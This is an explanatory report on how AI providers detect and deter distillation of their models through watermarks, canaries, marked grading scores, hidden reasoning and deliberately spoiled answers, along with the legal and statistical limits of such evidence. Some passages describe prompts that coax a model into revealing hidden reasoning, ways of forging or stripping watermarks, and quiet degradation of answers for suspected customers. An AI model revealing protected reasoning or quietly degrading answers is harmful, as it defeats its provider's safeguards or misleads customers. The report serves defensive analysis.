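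A planted association should weaken less, because it depends mainly on the number of marked examples, but Ma and colleagues assumed a single teacher and didn't test a mixture of teachers.

### Further training and compression

A company rarely releases a model straight after distillation. Chang and colleagues continued training their marked students on data without a watermark and then repeated the gradient test. Before this further training, the test had detected essentially all of them at a 5% false-positive rate.

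| Further training | 1-token window | 2-token window | 3-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on code and science reasoning | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics in eight languages | 33% | 27% | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning, three kinds of task | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures in the first row are what false positives alone would produce. That fine-tuning used only 1,900 examples, no more than the original distillation used, and did little harm to the students' performance. Their scores rose by 1 to 5 points on GSM8K and fell by 1 to 4 on harder problems. A company could therefore hide the watermark from the gradient test through routine training, without knowing the watermark was there.

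The seemingly reassuring result for reinforcement learning comes from very light runs, which moved the students' parameters less than a tenth as far as fine-tuning did. The accused companies would probably train for much longer, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then.

In one case, after students were fine-tuned on code and science, counting tokens with a one-token window detected 39% of them, while the gradient test detected 3%. A provider should therefore run both tests and correct the p-value for having run two.

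Access to the student's weights helps much more. When run on the exact traces the students had trained on, the open-weight test still detected 92% to 100% of the fine-tuned students at a 5% false-positive rate. On new prompts, its detection rate was 41 to 87 points lower. Chang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to memorised traces and call it an ideal case, since their black-box tester has neither the weights nor the traces. But a provider that stored the answers it sent to suspicious accounts has many of those traces, and it can get the weights if the model is published. If the distiller rewrote the answers before training, the provider would lose this advantage, because its stored copies would no longer match the training data. The researchers tested rewriting and further training separately, but a distiller could do both.

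Compression did little to help a distiller evade detection. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, by storing its parameters less precisely or deleting the least important ones. Storing the parameters in 8 bits or deleting a tenth of them kept the students usable and reduced detection by at most three points. More drastic compression weakened the watermark but lowered the students' accuracy from about 71% to 62% or less.

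### Taking only scores

A distiller who uses the teacher only as a grader collects no text that could carry a watermark. Just Security says DeepSeek used Claude this way.

*Radioactive Feedback*, published in October 2026, puts the marker in the scores. The provider lists several choices that come up in answers, each with two good alternatives. Some are conventions, such as writing "Therefore" or "So" before a conclusion. Others are methods, such as solving a counting problem directly or by inclusion and exclusion (adding overlapping groups, then subtracting the overlaps). The provider picks a favoured alternative for each choice, and the list of these picks is its code.

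The grader first works out an ordinary score *r*₀ between 0 and 100. If the score is at least 60 and the answer clearly uses one of the two alternatives, the grader returns

$$r = \min\big(100,\ r_0 + 5s\big)$$

where *s* is +1 for the favoured alternative and −1 for the other. An answer worth 80 gets 85 if it counts directly and 75 if it uses inclusion and exclusion, assuming the provider favours direct counting. Over many attempts, the student learns to choose the method that earns more. The adjustment can reverse the order of two answers only if their true scores are no more than 10 points apart.

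The provider tests a suspect by sending it new problems that each involve one of the choices. A correct answer counts as +1 if it uses the favoured alternative and −1 if it uses the other. All other answers count as zero. The provider then compares the suspect's average with those of reference models that never received the marked scores.

The researchers trained three students, each with three different graders, on codes with four choices. Students trained on marked scores followed the code 7.6 to 15.4 percentage points more often than students trained on unmarked ones. The effect was largest for Qwen3-30B-A3B with GPT-6 Astra as the grader. Students trained on marked scores also did better at the tasks, by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

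In the two settings with a full detection test, all eight marked students scored higher than all 100 reference models, giving a p-value of 1/101. None of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold, but that is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 7%. Four two-way choices allow only 16 codes, so a model that wasn't trained on the marked outputs could naturally have the same preferences. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the reference models, as with natural fingerprints, not on the secrecy of the code.

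Ordinary further training weakened conventions such as the choice of "Therefore" but didn't erase them, and preferences for certain methods barely changed after 1,024 steps of fine-tuning. Training aimed at the marked habits was more effective, with one version cutting the effect from 15.4 points to 7.2 and another, which used reinforcement learning, cutting it to 1.8. A distiller would need some idea of which habits to target, and there are many possible habits to check when the marker could be a preference for one way of solving a problem.

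The researchers had more control than a provider would have, because they wrote the grader's instructions and included the code in them. A distiller writes its own instructions, so the provider would have to recognise a grading request and add its preference without disturbing the format. If the distiller asks only whether an answer passes or fails, a shift of five points will rarely change the reply.

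### What removal costs the distiller

Pan and colleagues needed 31.8 hours on eight Nvidia H800 chips, or about 254 chip-hours, to rewrite 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. The table applies that rate to the campaigns Anthropic alleges, assuming a rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

| Alleged distiller | Exchanges | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 190 | $600 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 4,300 | $13,000 |
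| MiniMax | 13 million | 16,500 | $50,000 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 192,000 | $580,000 |

These rough estimates are probably low. Long reasoning traces and programming sessions may be ten times the length of the pairs in the experiment, and a rewriter good enough to preserve them would cost more per token. A tenfold increase would bring the cost to about $130,000 for Moonshot's alleged collection and $5.8 million for Alibaba's. The second figure is close to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training its V3 model. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

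The distiller can also rewrite only the answers it keeps after filtering. With 1,000 chips, rewriting Moonshot's alleged collection at the original rate would take less than five hours. The agencies describe companies that already watch such costs closely, buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. According to SecureWorld, these companies choose between ways to access a model partly by price. The added expense of rewriting wouldn't stop a well-funded company.

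Neutralising takes much less time to prepare, 3.6 hours on the same eight chips, but it slows the student down whenever it is in use. The delay was 6.8 milliseconds per token, or 3.4 seconds for an answer of 500 tokens. A company selling access to the student would incur this delay on every answer.

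## What a positive result proves

A provider that finds its marker in a competitor's model will probably want to make three claims: the model learned from marked text, the competitor collected that text through the provider's API, and the collection broke the terms of service. The marker is direct evidence only of the first claim. To show who collected the text, the provider needs other evidence, such as account records. Whether the collection broke the terms depends on what the collector had agreed to.

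A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model inherits what that model learned, so a positive result doesn't prove that the company itself trained on the teacher's answers. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) describes a hypothetical startup whose product uses an open model that another company had distilled without permission. The startup never handled the teacher's answers and didn't know about them, but its product could still carry the marker.

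### How marked text reaches an innocent developer

Developers who collect web text also pick up model answers that customers have published. More of those answers have carried a watermark since August 2026, when Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in every country. As watermarked text accumulates on the web, the training data of most large models trained on recent pages will eventually include some of it.

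A low p-value in a watermark test is evidence only that the suspect model trained on some marked text. Once nearly every new model has picked up some from the web, that is weak evidence of distillation. The provider would have to show that the suspect learned the watermark much more strongly than a model would from web data alone.

It isn't clear how much marked text a developer might pick up from the web. If a developer collects 10 trillion tokens of web text and one in a thousand comes from a provider's marked answers, the collection contains 10 billion marked tokens. That is about six times as many as Moonshot's alleged exchanges would contain at 500 tokens each. The watermark might be too diluted to detect, but the experiments on dilution used training sets far too small to settle this.

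The provider could estimate the background level by testing control models from developers it trusts. The control models would have to be recent, since a model trained before Anthropic introduced its watermark can't have picked it up from the web.

A developer can also train on a provider's outputs innocently by using a public synthetic dataset, such as the published training data for OLMo 2. A developer who downloads one has no contract with the provider.

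Some customers also have permission to train on a provider's answers. Variant, an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on monopoly, explains in its legal analysis *License to Distill* that Anthropic's terms give users whatever rights exist in Claude's outputs. The terms forbid using the service to train competing models, but a shop that trains a small model to sort its customers' emails isn't obviously competing with Anthropic, and its model could still carry the watermark.

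Developers can also buy model outputs from third parties. Variant describes users who sell records of their conversations, for example through a browser extension. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so the provider may have a claim against the seller but not the buyer, unless the two worked together. A buyer who knows that the seller broke the terms is more to blame than one who doesn't, but the marker would look the same in either buyer's model.

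### Limiting a marker to certain accounts

A provider can narrow these possibilities by using a separate watermark key for the accounts it suspects. Suppose it uses one key for a reseller's 20,000 accounts and another for everyone else. Most of the marked text on the web would then carry the general key's pattern. If a suspect model shows the reseller's pattern clearly and the general pattern hardly at all, its training data probably came through the reseller.

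A canary can also help show when the data was collected. If the provider sends it only in the first two weeks of July, a dataset published in June can't be the source of the canary. Before accusing anyone, the provider should search the web and public datasets for the canary, because a published copy would give the suspect an innocent explanation.

These precautions don't identify the collector. The reseller might have sold its records to several companies, or one of its ordinary customers might have published some answers. The evidence would be stronger if the provider had traced certain accounts to a company's own staff, sent a canary only to those accounts, and later found it in that company's model. The provider could then show who received the canary from the account records, and that it was used in training from the model's behaviour.

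### How many accusations would be right

Statistical errors add to the risk of a false accusation. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 models, 100 of which trained on marked text, and the test has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The test would flag 90 of those 100 models and 45 of the other 900, so only two in three of the 135 flagged models trained on marked text.

In general, if π is the share of tested models that trained on marked text, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged model trained on it is

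$$P = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}$$

With a stricter threshold that lowers the false-positive rate to 0.1%, more than 98% of flagged models would have trained on marked text, even if the true-positive rate fell to 60%. Independent evidence about the suspect also helps. If account records already raise π, the probability that the company trained on the answers, to 50%, a positive result from the original test raises it to about 95%.

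These figures don't account for models that got marked text innocently, from the web or public datasets. If a third of the 100 models that trained on marked text got it that way, only about 60 of the 135 models accused of collecting it through the API would have done so, which is fewer than half.

Testing many models creates further false alarms. A provider that tests 500 innocent models at a threshold of 0.001 should expect 0.5 false alarms and has about a 39% chance of at least one. If it tests each model on ten subjects and accuses the company after any positive result, it should expect five false alarms.

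To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1% over 500 tests, the provider can set the threshold for each test at 0.01 divided by 500, or 0.00002. The gradient test in *Watermark Basins* can't meet that threshold with 1,000 keys, because its lowest possible p-value is 0.001. It would need at least 50,000 keys, which would take about 22,500 hours to prepare on one graphics processor at the rate reported for the original experiment.

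Repeating a test with new prompts may not catch a false alarm. Some keys happen to favour words that are also common in the output of a model that never trained on the provider's answers, and they would probably flag that model again. A second key, drawn independently and used for a different part of the provider's answers, is a better check. A provider that makes an accusation should also disclose how many models, subjects and keys it tried, since one very low p-value means little if hundreds of unsuccessful tests go unreported.

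### Forged markers

Spoofing means producing text that carries someone else's watermark without having their key. Canaries are even easier to forge, because anyone who notices one can copy it.

To forge a green-list watermark, an attacker collects many marked answers and compares their word choices with those in unmarked text. Suppose "gray" and "overcast" are normally equally likely after "and", but the marked model chooses "gray" 88% of the time. Twenty examples will usually be enough to reveal the preference. The attacker repeats this for many contexts and writes new text that uses the favoured words. Research has shown that ordinary access to a marked model can be enough to forge its watermark.

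The attacker doesn't need to know the whole green list. In a 200-token text, an attacker who places green tokens at 60 positions and leaves the other 140 to chance gets about 130 green tokens, enough to pass the usual threshold of *z* = 4. A longer window makes forgery harder, for the same reason that it makes the watermark harder for a student to learn.

Someone who wanted to frame a developer could publish text with a forged watermark as a free dataset. If the developer trained on it, its model could carry the watermark of a provider whose answers the developer had never used. An attacker could also publish genuine watermarked answers, but forgery lets them produce far more text than they collected from the provider, on subjects of their choice.

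Stored answers offer some protection against forgery. If the provider obtains a suspicious dataset, it can check whether the passages match answers it sent. If it has the suspect model's weights, it can run the test on both stored answers and new answers about the same subjects. A much stronger result on the stored answers suggests that the model was trained on those particular texts. A forger without copies of them couldn't easily produce that difference.

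In a black-box test, a company that hosts another developer's model could also fake a positive result by adding the watermark's favoured words to the model's answers. The tester should therefore use the developer's own service or, if the weights are public, run the model independently.

### Convincing someone who doesn't have the key

A court or regulator would want to check the provider's result, but would need the secret key to do so. Publishing the key lets anyone forge the watermark or use the detector to remove it, while keeping it secret means outsiders have to trust the provider making the accusation.

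Anyone assessing the result would also have to trust that the provider didn't search for a favorable key after seeing the suspect's answers. The best of 1,000 randomly drawn keys will typically give a p-value of about 0.001 for an innocent model. A provider that reported only that key would seem to have strong evidence.

The provider can answer this objection by committing to its key in advance. It runs the key through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, and publishes the code before sending any marked answers. Nobody can feasibly recover a long random key from the code or find another key that produces the same code. In a dispute, the provider gives the key to an examiner, who runs it through the same function and checks that the result matches the published code.

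The provider can commit to the test in the same way before it queries the suspect. The commitment should cover the prompts, the number of tokens, the rules for discarding repeats and the threshold for an accusation. An examiner should also ask how many keys the provider committed to, because a provider could publish codes for 1,000 keys and reveal only the most useful one.

Short secrets need extra protection. The twenty coin tosses in the opening example have only about a million possible outcomes, so a competitor could hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random string before hashing prevents this.

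For Aaronson's method, an examiner can check the false-positive calculation exactly. Sander and colleagues explain that if a text of *T* tokens carries no watermark, its total score *S* follows a gamma distribution with shape *T* and scale 1. The p-value is therefore

$$p = \Pr[\mathrm{Gamma}(T,1) > S]$$

The exact formula matters for short records. For example, a total of 37.5 from 25 choices is 2.5 standard deviations above average. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.006, but the exact value is about 0.013, so the approximation overstates the evidence by a factor of about two.

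The formula assumes that the tester followed the procedure correctly. Running the test on control models can expose mistakes, such as scoring text that the suspect copied from a prompt. An examiner could hide the suspect among comparable models and the real key among decoys so that the people running the test don't know which result would support the accusation.

A neutral examiner could keep the key confidential while inspecting the provider's logs, the accused company's training data, and the company's records of where it got that data. The examiner could search the training data directly for the watermark. Sander and colleagues designed TextSeal to find marked passages within longer documents, and they report confident detection even when marked text is diluted tenfold. Such a search could settle questions about the source that a test of the finished model can't, but it requires the accused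 company's cooperation or a court with the power to compel it.

A provider could instead replace a key and publish the old one. Anyone could then repeat the test on models released before the key became public. But the old key would become much less useful for identifying where text came from, because anyone could use it to write a convincing forgery.

### The evidence behind public accusations

No major public accusation of distillation appears to have relied on a marker in a student's outputs. Anthropic attributed the campaigns it described in February to specific companies mainly from traffic records. It used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's campaign to particular researchers, and the accounts involved shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. The metadata for Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata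 and infrastructure, and found that the timing fitted the company's public product plans. Some of Anthropic's industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

This evidence mostly concerns who collected the answers. The timing of MiniMax's campaign links the collection to a product, but only indirectly. Anthropic said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it described the evidence without releasing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

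OpenAI disclosed less about the July campaign. Johnson reports that it gave no technical evidence for attributing the campaign to people working for Moonshot, and withheld further information "for security reasons". Its earlier accusation against DeepSeek also concerned access. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models. The law firm Winston & Strawn wrote in an undated note, *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft*, that OpenAI had provided no specific evidence that DeepSeek illegally accessed its secret data.

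In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI adds that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Its section on Moonshot lists the models and abilities that the company targeted, but doesn't explain how the agencies know that the data went into Kimi K3.

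*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to this lack of evidence in July. China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory on 9 September by saying that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies and companies may have unpublished evidence, including canaries, which they would have good reason to keep secret. Claude's text watermark came too late to support the July accusation.

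No court appears to have decided a case on the basis of such a marker either. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law describes a lawsuit, filed in February 2025, alleging that trade secrets were stolen by extracting data from a generative AI system. In May 2026 Tishler still knew of no published decision that directly addressed the issue.

The clearest courtroom evidence of distillation so far came from testimony. In the case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. He called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own.

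Validation may become an important defence against accusations of distillation, because the two can produce much the same traffic. Tishler asks how a provider could prove that a company trained on the answers it collected instead of just comparing them with its own model's answers. A canary that went only to the company's accounts and later appeared in its model would be strong evidence that the collected answers had entered training.

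Many of a US provider's legal claims depend more on how the distiller obtained the answers than on what it did with them. Variant argues that a copyright claim would probably fail because no person wrote the outputs, and that courts might not enforce a contractual ban on training. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* argues that learning from another model's answers may not infringe copyright. In Variant's view, the provider's strongest claims concern fake accounts and evaded bans, for which account records are better evidence than a watermark.

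A court might also treat mass collection as improper. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 case that Tishler discusses, the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. The appeals court held that this could be misappropriation of a trade secret, even though anyone could view each quote. No court has decided whether the same reasoning covers a model's answers. Even if a court ruled that it does, Variant expects that a US provider could rarely enforce a judgment against a company in China.

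## Marking outputs compared with withholding or spoiling them

A marker doesn't prevent distillation, and the provider may find evidence of the copying only months later, when the competitor is already selling the student model. A provider can instead withhold the most useful part of its model's output, or spoil the copy by altering answers so that a student trained on them performs poorly.

### What a summary keeps from a student

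Withholding mainly targets the reasoning trace. To measure what a distiller loses by getting only summaries, Anthropic trained student models on full or summarized traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes in open-source software. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to the Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

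In OpenAI's experiment on coding and defensive security, two students started from the same model and both received some reinforcement learning afterwards. The Japanese report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives their scores on two security benchmarks. The budget is the number of weighted tokens a student could write while working on a problem.

| Experiment | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
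|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SWE-bench Verified | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench, budget of about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI, SEC-bench Pro, budget of about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench, budget of about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The last row goes the other way, perhaps because students trained on full traces write longer reasoning and run out of room.

A student can still learn a lot from summaries. The share of the benefit they withhold depends on the student's score before training. If Anthropic's student had started at 60%, training on summaries would have raised its score by 11.8 points, compared with 20.4 for the full traces.

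### How hidden reasoning gets out

Hiding the reasoning is difficult because the customer holds a copy of it. In a long conversation, the model needs its earlier reasoning, so Anthropic's API returns it encrypted and the customer's software sends it back with each new message. The model can read this reasoning even though the customer can't, so a distiller can try to make the model write it out. OpenAI says the operators of the July campaign did this without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database.

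Anthropic has responded with three kinds of measure, according to 许:

- **Limits on returned reasoning.** Besides checking for edited conversations, Anthropic stops older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.
- **Classifiers.** Separate models look for attempts at extraction in two stages. They have caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to write it between particular tags.
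- **Penalties.** Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after their attacks began.

Anthropic has also tied reasoning on several models to the account that created it. A distiller that loses its account can no longer move its saved conversations to a new one and keep extracting from them.

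Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, and calls this "early evidence". The estimate measures reasoning data, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

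That figure doesn't show how much worse the resulting students are. A distiller who used to extract ten million traces would still get between 100,000 and a million. The students in the watermark experiments improved at school mathematics with fewer than 2,500 traces, although a company copying a leading model on many subjects would want far more. The figure also leaves out ordinary answers and summaries, which distillers can still collect. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so a method that its classifiers miss would make the reduction look larger than it is.

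OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports a different measure, the success rate of simulated attacks. Six attacking models tried to extract reasoning, changing their approach as they saw the replies. They got reasoning from earlier questions 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. As 日本時事新聞 points out, both the model and the defences changed between the two tests, so the improvement can't be credited to the defences alone.

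At a 0.2% success rate, a large network of accounts would still succeed sometimes. If each of the 16,000 prompts that OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July had been one such attack, about 32 would have succeeded, compared with about 8,600 at the old rate. But real distillers may find methods that the six attacking models didn't.

Neither company's checks on reasoning would stop a distiller who uses the teacher only to grade answers. OpenAI revised its usage policy on 20 November to forbid grading, ranking and selecting data for a competing model. It also requires companies that resell direct access to its models to get approval first. These rules give OpenAI clearer grounds for closing accounts, but it still has to find the accounts that break them.

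### What honest developers pay

Anthropic says its classifiers' false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests they block, is below 0.1%. At that rate, a provider that handles 100 million requests a day could block up to 100,000 legitimate ones. If one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt and the classifiers catch 90% of those, up to about half of all blocked requests would be legitimate. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so customers pay for legitimate requests that are blocked by mistake. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's account gives no false-positive rate.

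The checks on returned reasoning affect developers who never trigger a classifier. Software for long tasks often replaces old messages with a summary to save space, inserts reminders or changes the available tools partway through. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses, but they now cause an error unless the developer chooses to have the reasoning dropped. Dropping it can make the model write many more tokens. The rule covers new API accounts on four models and every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic offers its own tools for summarising conversations and changing tools, and Claude Code users don't need to do anything.

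OpenAI's newer API automatically drops the reasoning after such an edit. The model then has to reason again, which takes more time, costs the customer more, and can make the answer worse.

O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning at all. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and someone running an agent may need to read them to notice that it has stopped following instructions. A summary might leave out the early warning that would have let them stop the agent before it deleted something. The objection is stronger for agents that work unattended than for a chatbot whose user reads every answer.

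许 reports that Anthropic has given up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away. Anthropic says this loss makes it easier for a provider to do nothing, and warns that distillers will move to less protected models unless other companies also act.

### Answers that teach badly

Spoiling an output makes it poor training data for a distiller while leaving it looking useful. Claude Code's decoy tools were apparently meant to spoil recordings of agents this way, while researchers have mostly worked on spoiling reasoning traces.

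*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes which token the teacher writes, with the help of a small stand-in for the unknown student. The provider makes a second copy of the stand-in and shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task. At each position, it compares the two copies. If the damaged copy finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token should push a student the same way, towards doing the task badly. The teacher therefore favours it. The new score for token *k* is

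$$\frac{\log p_T(k)}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{damaged}}(k)}{p_{\mathrm{original}}(k)}$$

where *p*_T is the teacher's probability, τ the temperature, ε the size of the shift and λ the strength of the effect. With τ = 1, λ = 0.015 and ε = 0.01, a token that the damaged copy finds twice as likely has its weight multiplied by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

A related method, DOGe, retrains the teacher so that its ordinary output has this effect without a calculation for every token. In *Trace Rewriting*, Ma and colleagues planted associations such as "x137 = 666" and also had their second model rewrite traces to be less useful for training. This lowered students' accuracy, while the teacher's answers stayed as accurate or improved with help from the larger rewriting model.

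Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, avoid both the stand-in and the rewriter. They have the teacher answer 200 problems normally and again in a strange style, and record the average difference in its internal activations. Adding a small multiple of that difference while the model writes pushes it towards the style. They use four:

- informal notes;
- a digression about something unrelated before the solution;
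- a wrong attempt that the model then retracts;
- dense technical jargon.

A secret key and the details of the request determine the style of each marked answer, so a distiller doesn't see one consistent pattern to filter out. The provider gives these answers only to customers it suspects of distillation.

The teacher was Gemma-3-12B. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, mixing the four styles lowered the accuracy of three students by 9% to just over 11%. On the harder MATH500, two of them lost about 10% to 12%, and the third, Llama-3.1-8B, lost 5.7%. Qwen3-8B, the strongest student, lost 6% to 7% on both tests. Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe the loss to the teacher as minimal. The digressions alone cut one student's accuracy by up to 32%, but the teacher scored higher on GSM8K with them than with any other style.

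They also ran the two older methods on the same teacher. After they removed broken answers from the training data, all three methods harmed students about equally, but the answers differed between methods.

| | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Style steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with repetition loops | 10.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Answers with no final result | 19.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Time for 20 problems (200 seconds undefended) | 719 s | 1,107 s | 236 s |

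This comparison comes from the developers of the third method. When testing antidistillation sampling, they paired the Gemma teacher with a stand-in model from the Qwen family, which divides text into tokens differently. This mismatch may explain some of antidistillation sampling's poor results.

Accuracy alone can be misleading in such tests. With DOGe at its strongest workable setting, a student trained on unfiltered answers still reached 91% accuracy, because each answer contained an intact solution before the text collapsed into repetition. A provider looking only at that score would see that the defence had failed to hurt the student but miss that it had also made customers' answers much worse.

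Rewriting is again the main weakness. The older paraphraser Dipper didn't repair the spoiled traces, but Qwen2.5-14B did when told to remove irrelevant passages and write like "a single careful tutor". Traces spoiled by digressions, wrong attempts or jargon were more useful for training after this rewriting than before. They were long and detailed, and the rewriting model could put the detail in order. A distiller who rewrites everything to remove a possible watermark may therefore also undo the spoiling.

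The provider also has to recognise most of the distiller's requests. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay spoiled half of the training answers or fewer, students did about as well as with none spoiled. The harm became pronounced only at 75%. A distiller who spreads its requests over thousands of accounts therefore needs only half of those requests to escape detection. A distiller who notices the odd style of spoiled answers can also discard them, so Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, make detectability part of the design of such a defence.

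### Customers suspected by mistake

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This is attractive because distillers who are banned know they have been caught and can open another account. Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue that a distiller who keeps collecting spoiled answers wastes money and discovers the problem only after training.

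If a provider spoils outputs for suspected distillers and wrongly suspects 0.1% of a million honest customers, a thousand customers will get worse answers without knowing it. They may put those answers into a product, whereas if their requests were blocked, they could complain or use another model. Ordinary customers of a reseller that a distiller also uses would be especially likely to get spoiled answers, because their requests come through the same accounts as the distiller's.

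The experiments give some idea of what these customers would receive. Ngo and Chattopadhyay asked their teacher model for plain, elementary English while steering it towards jargon, and it wrote of "the magnitude of pecuniary remittance" in a problem about buying a wallet. They present this as an advantage because a distiller can't switch the defence off with an instruction, but neither can a wrongly suspected customer. In another example, stronger steering made the model round a number too early and answer $9.96 instead of $10. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not measure the harm to customers flagged by mistake.

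Anthropic has used hidden interventions for a related purpose. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in June, it said that safeguards on Fable 5 would quietly make the model less effective at some work on developing AI models. The methods included altered prompts and the kind of steering that Ngo and Chattopadhyay use. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It also said that its interventions against some other problems, including distillation, would be visible to the user, so it was not then following the approach that the agencies later recommended.

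### Combining the measures

Some of these measures work against each other. An account banned within two hours receives few canaries, so a provider that wants proof of training has to let some copying continue. Successful withholding also weakens a watermark test, because less of the student model's training data carries the watermark. Spoiling works best when its pattern keeps changing, but a canary has to stay the same long enough for the student to learn it.

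A watermark combines more easily with withholding, because the provider can mark the answers and summaries it still shows. It can watermark every customer's outputs with little effect on quality, and keep canaries for accounts it has other reasons to suspect.

| Measure | What it shows or prevents | Cost to users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request markers | Show what kind of channel a request came through | Hidden collection of information about them | The distiller changes its software, and the student carries no trace |
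| Canaries | Show that a model learned from particular answers | Odd details, false facts or extra steps in some answers | Filters remove them, or someone copies them into other text |
| Watermarks | Show that a text came from the provider's model, or that a student learned from such text | Little visible effect at ordinary strength | Rewriting, dilution and further training hide them, and innocent developers pick up marked text |
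| Withholding | Keeps most reasoning traces from distillers | Less view of the model's work, changes to software and some wrongly blocked requests | Distillers trick the model into revealing its reasoning, or train on answers and summaries |
| Spoiling | Makes collected answers less useful for training | Confusing or wrong answers for customers suspected by mistake | A capable model rewrites the answers, or too many of the distiller's accounts go unnoticed |
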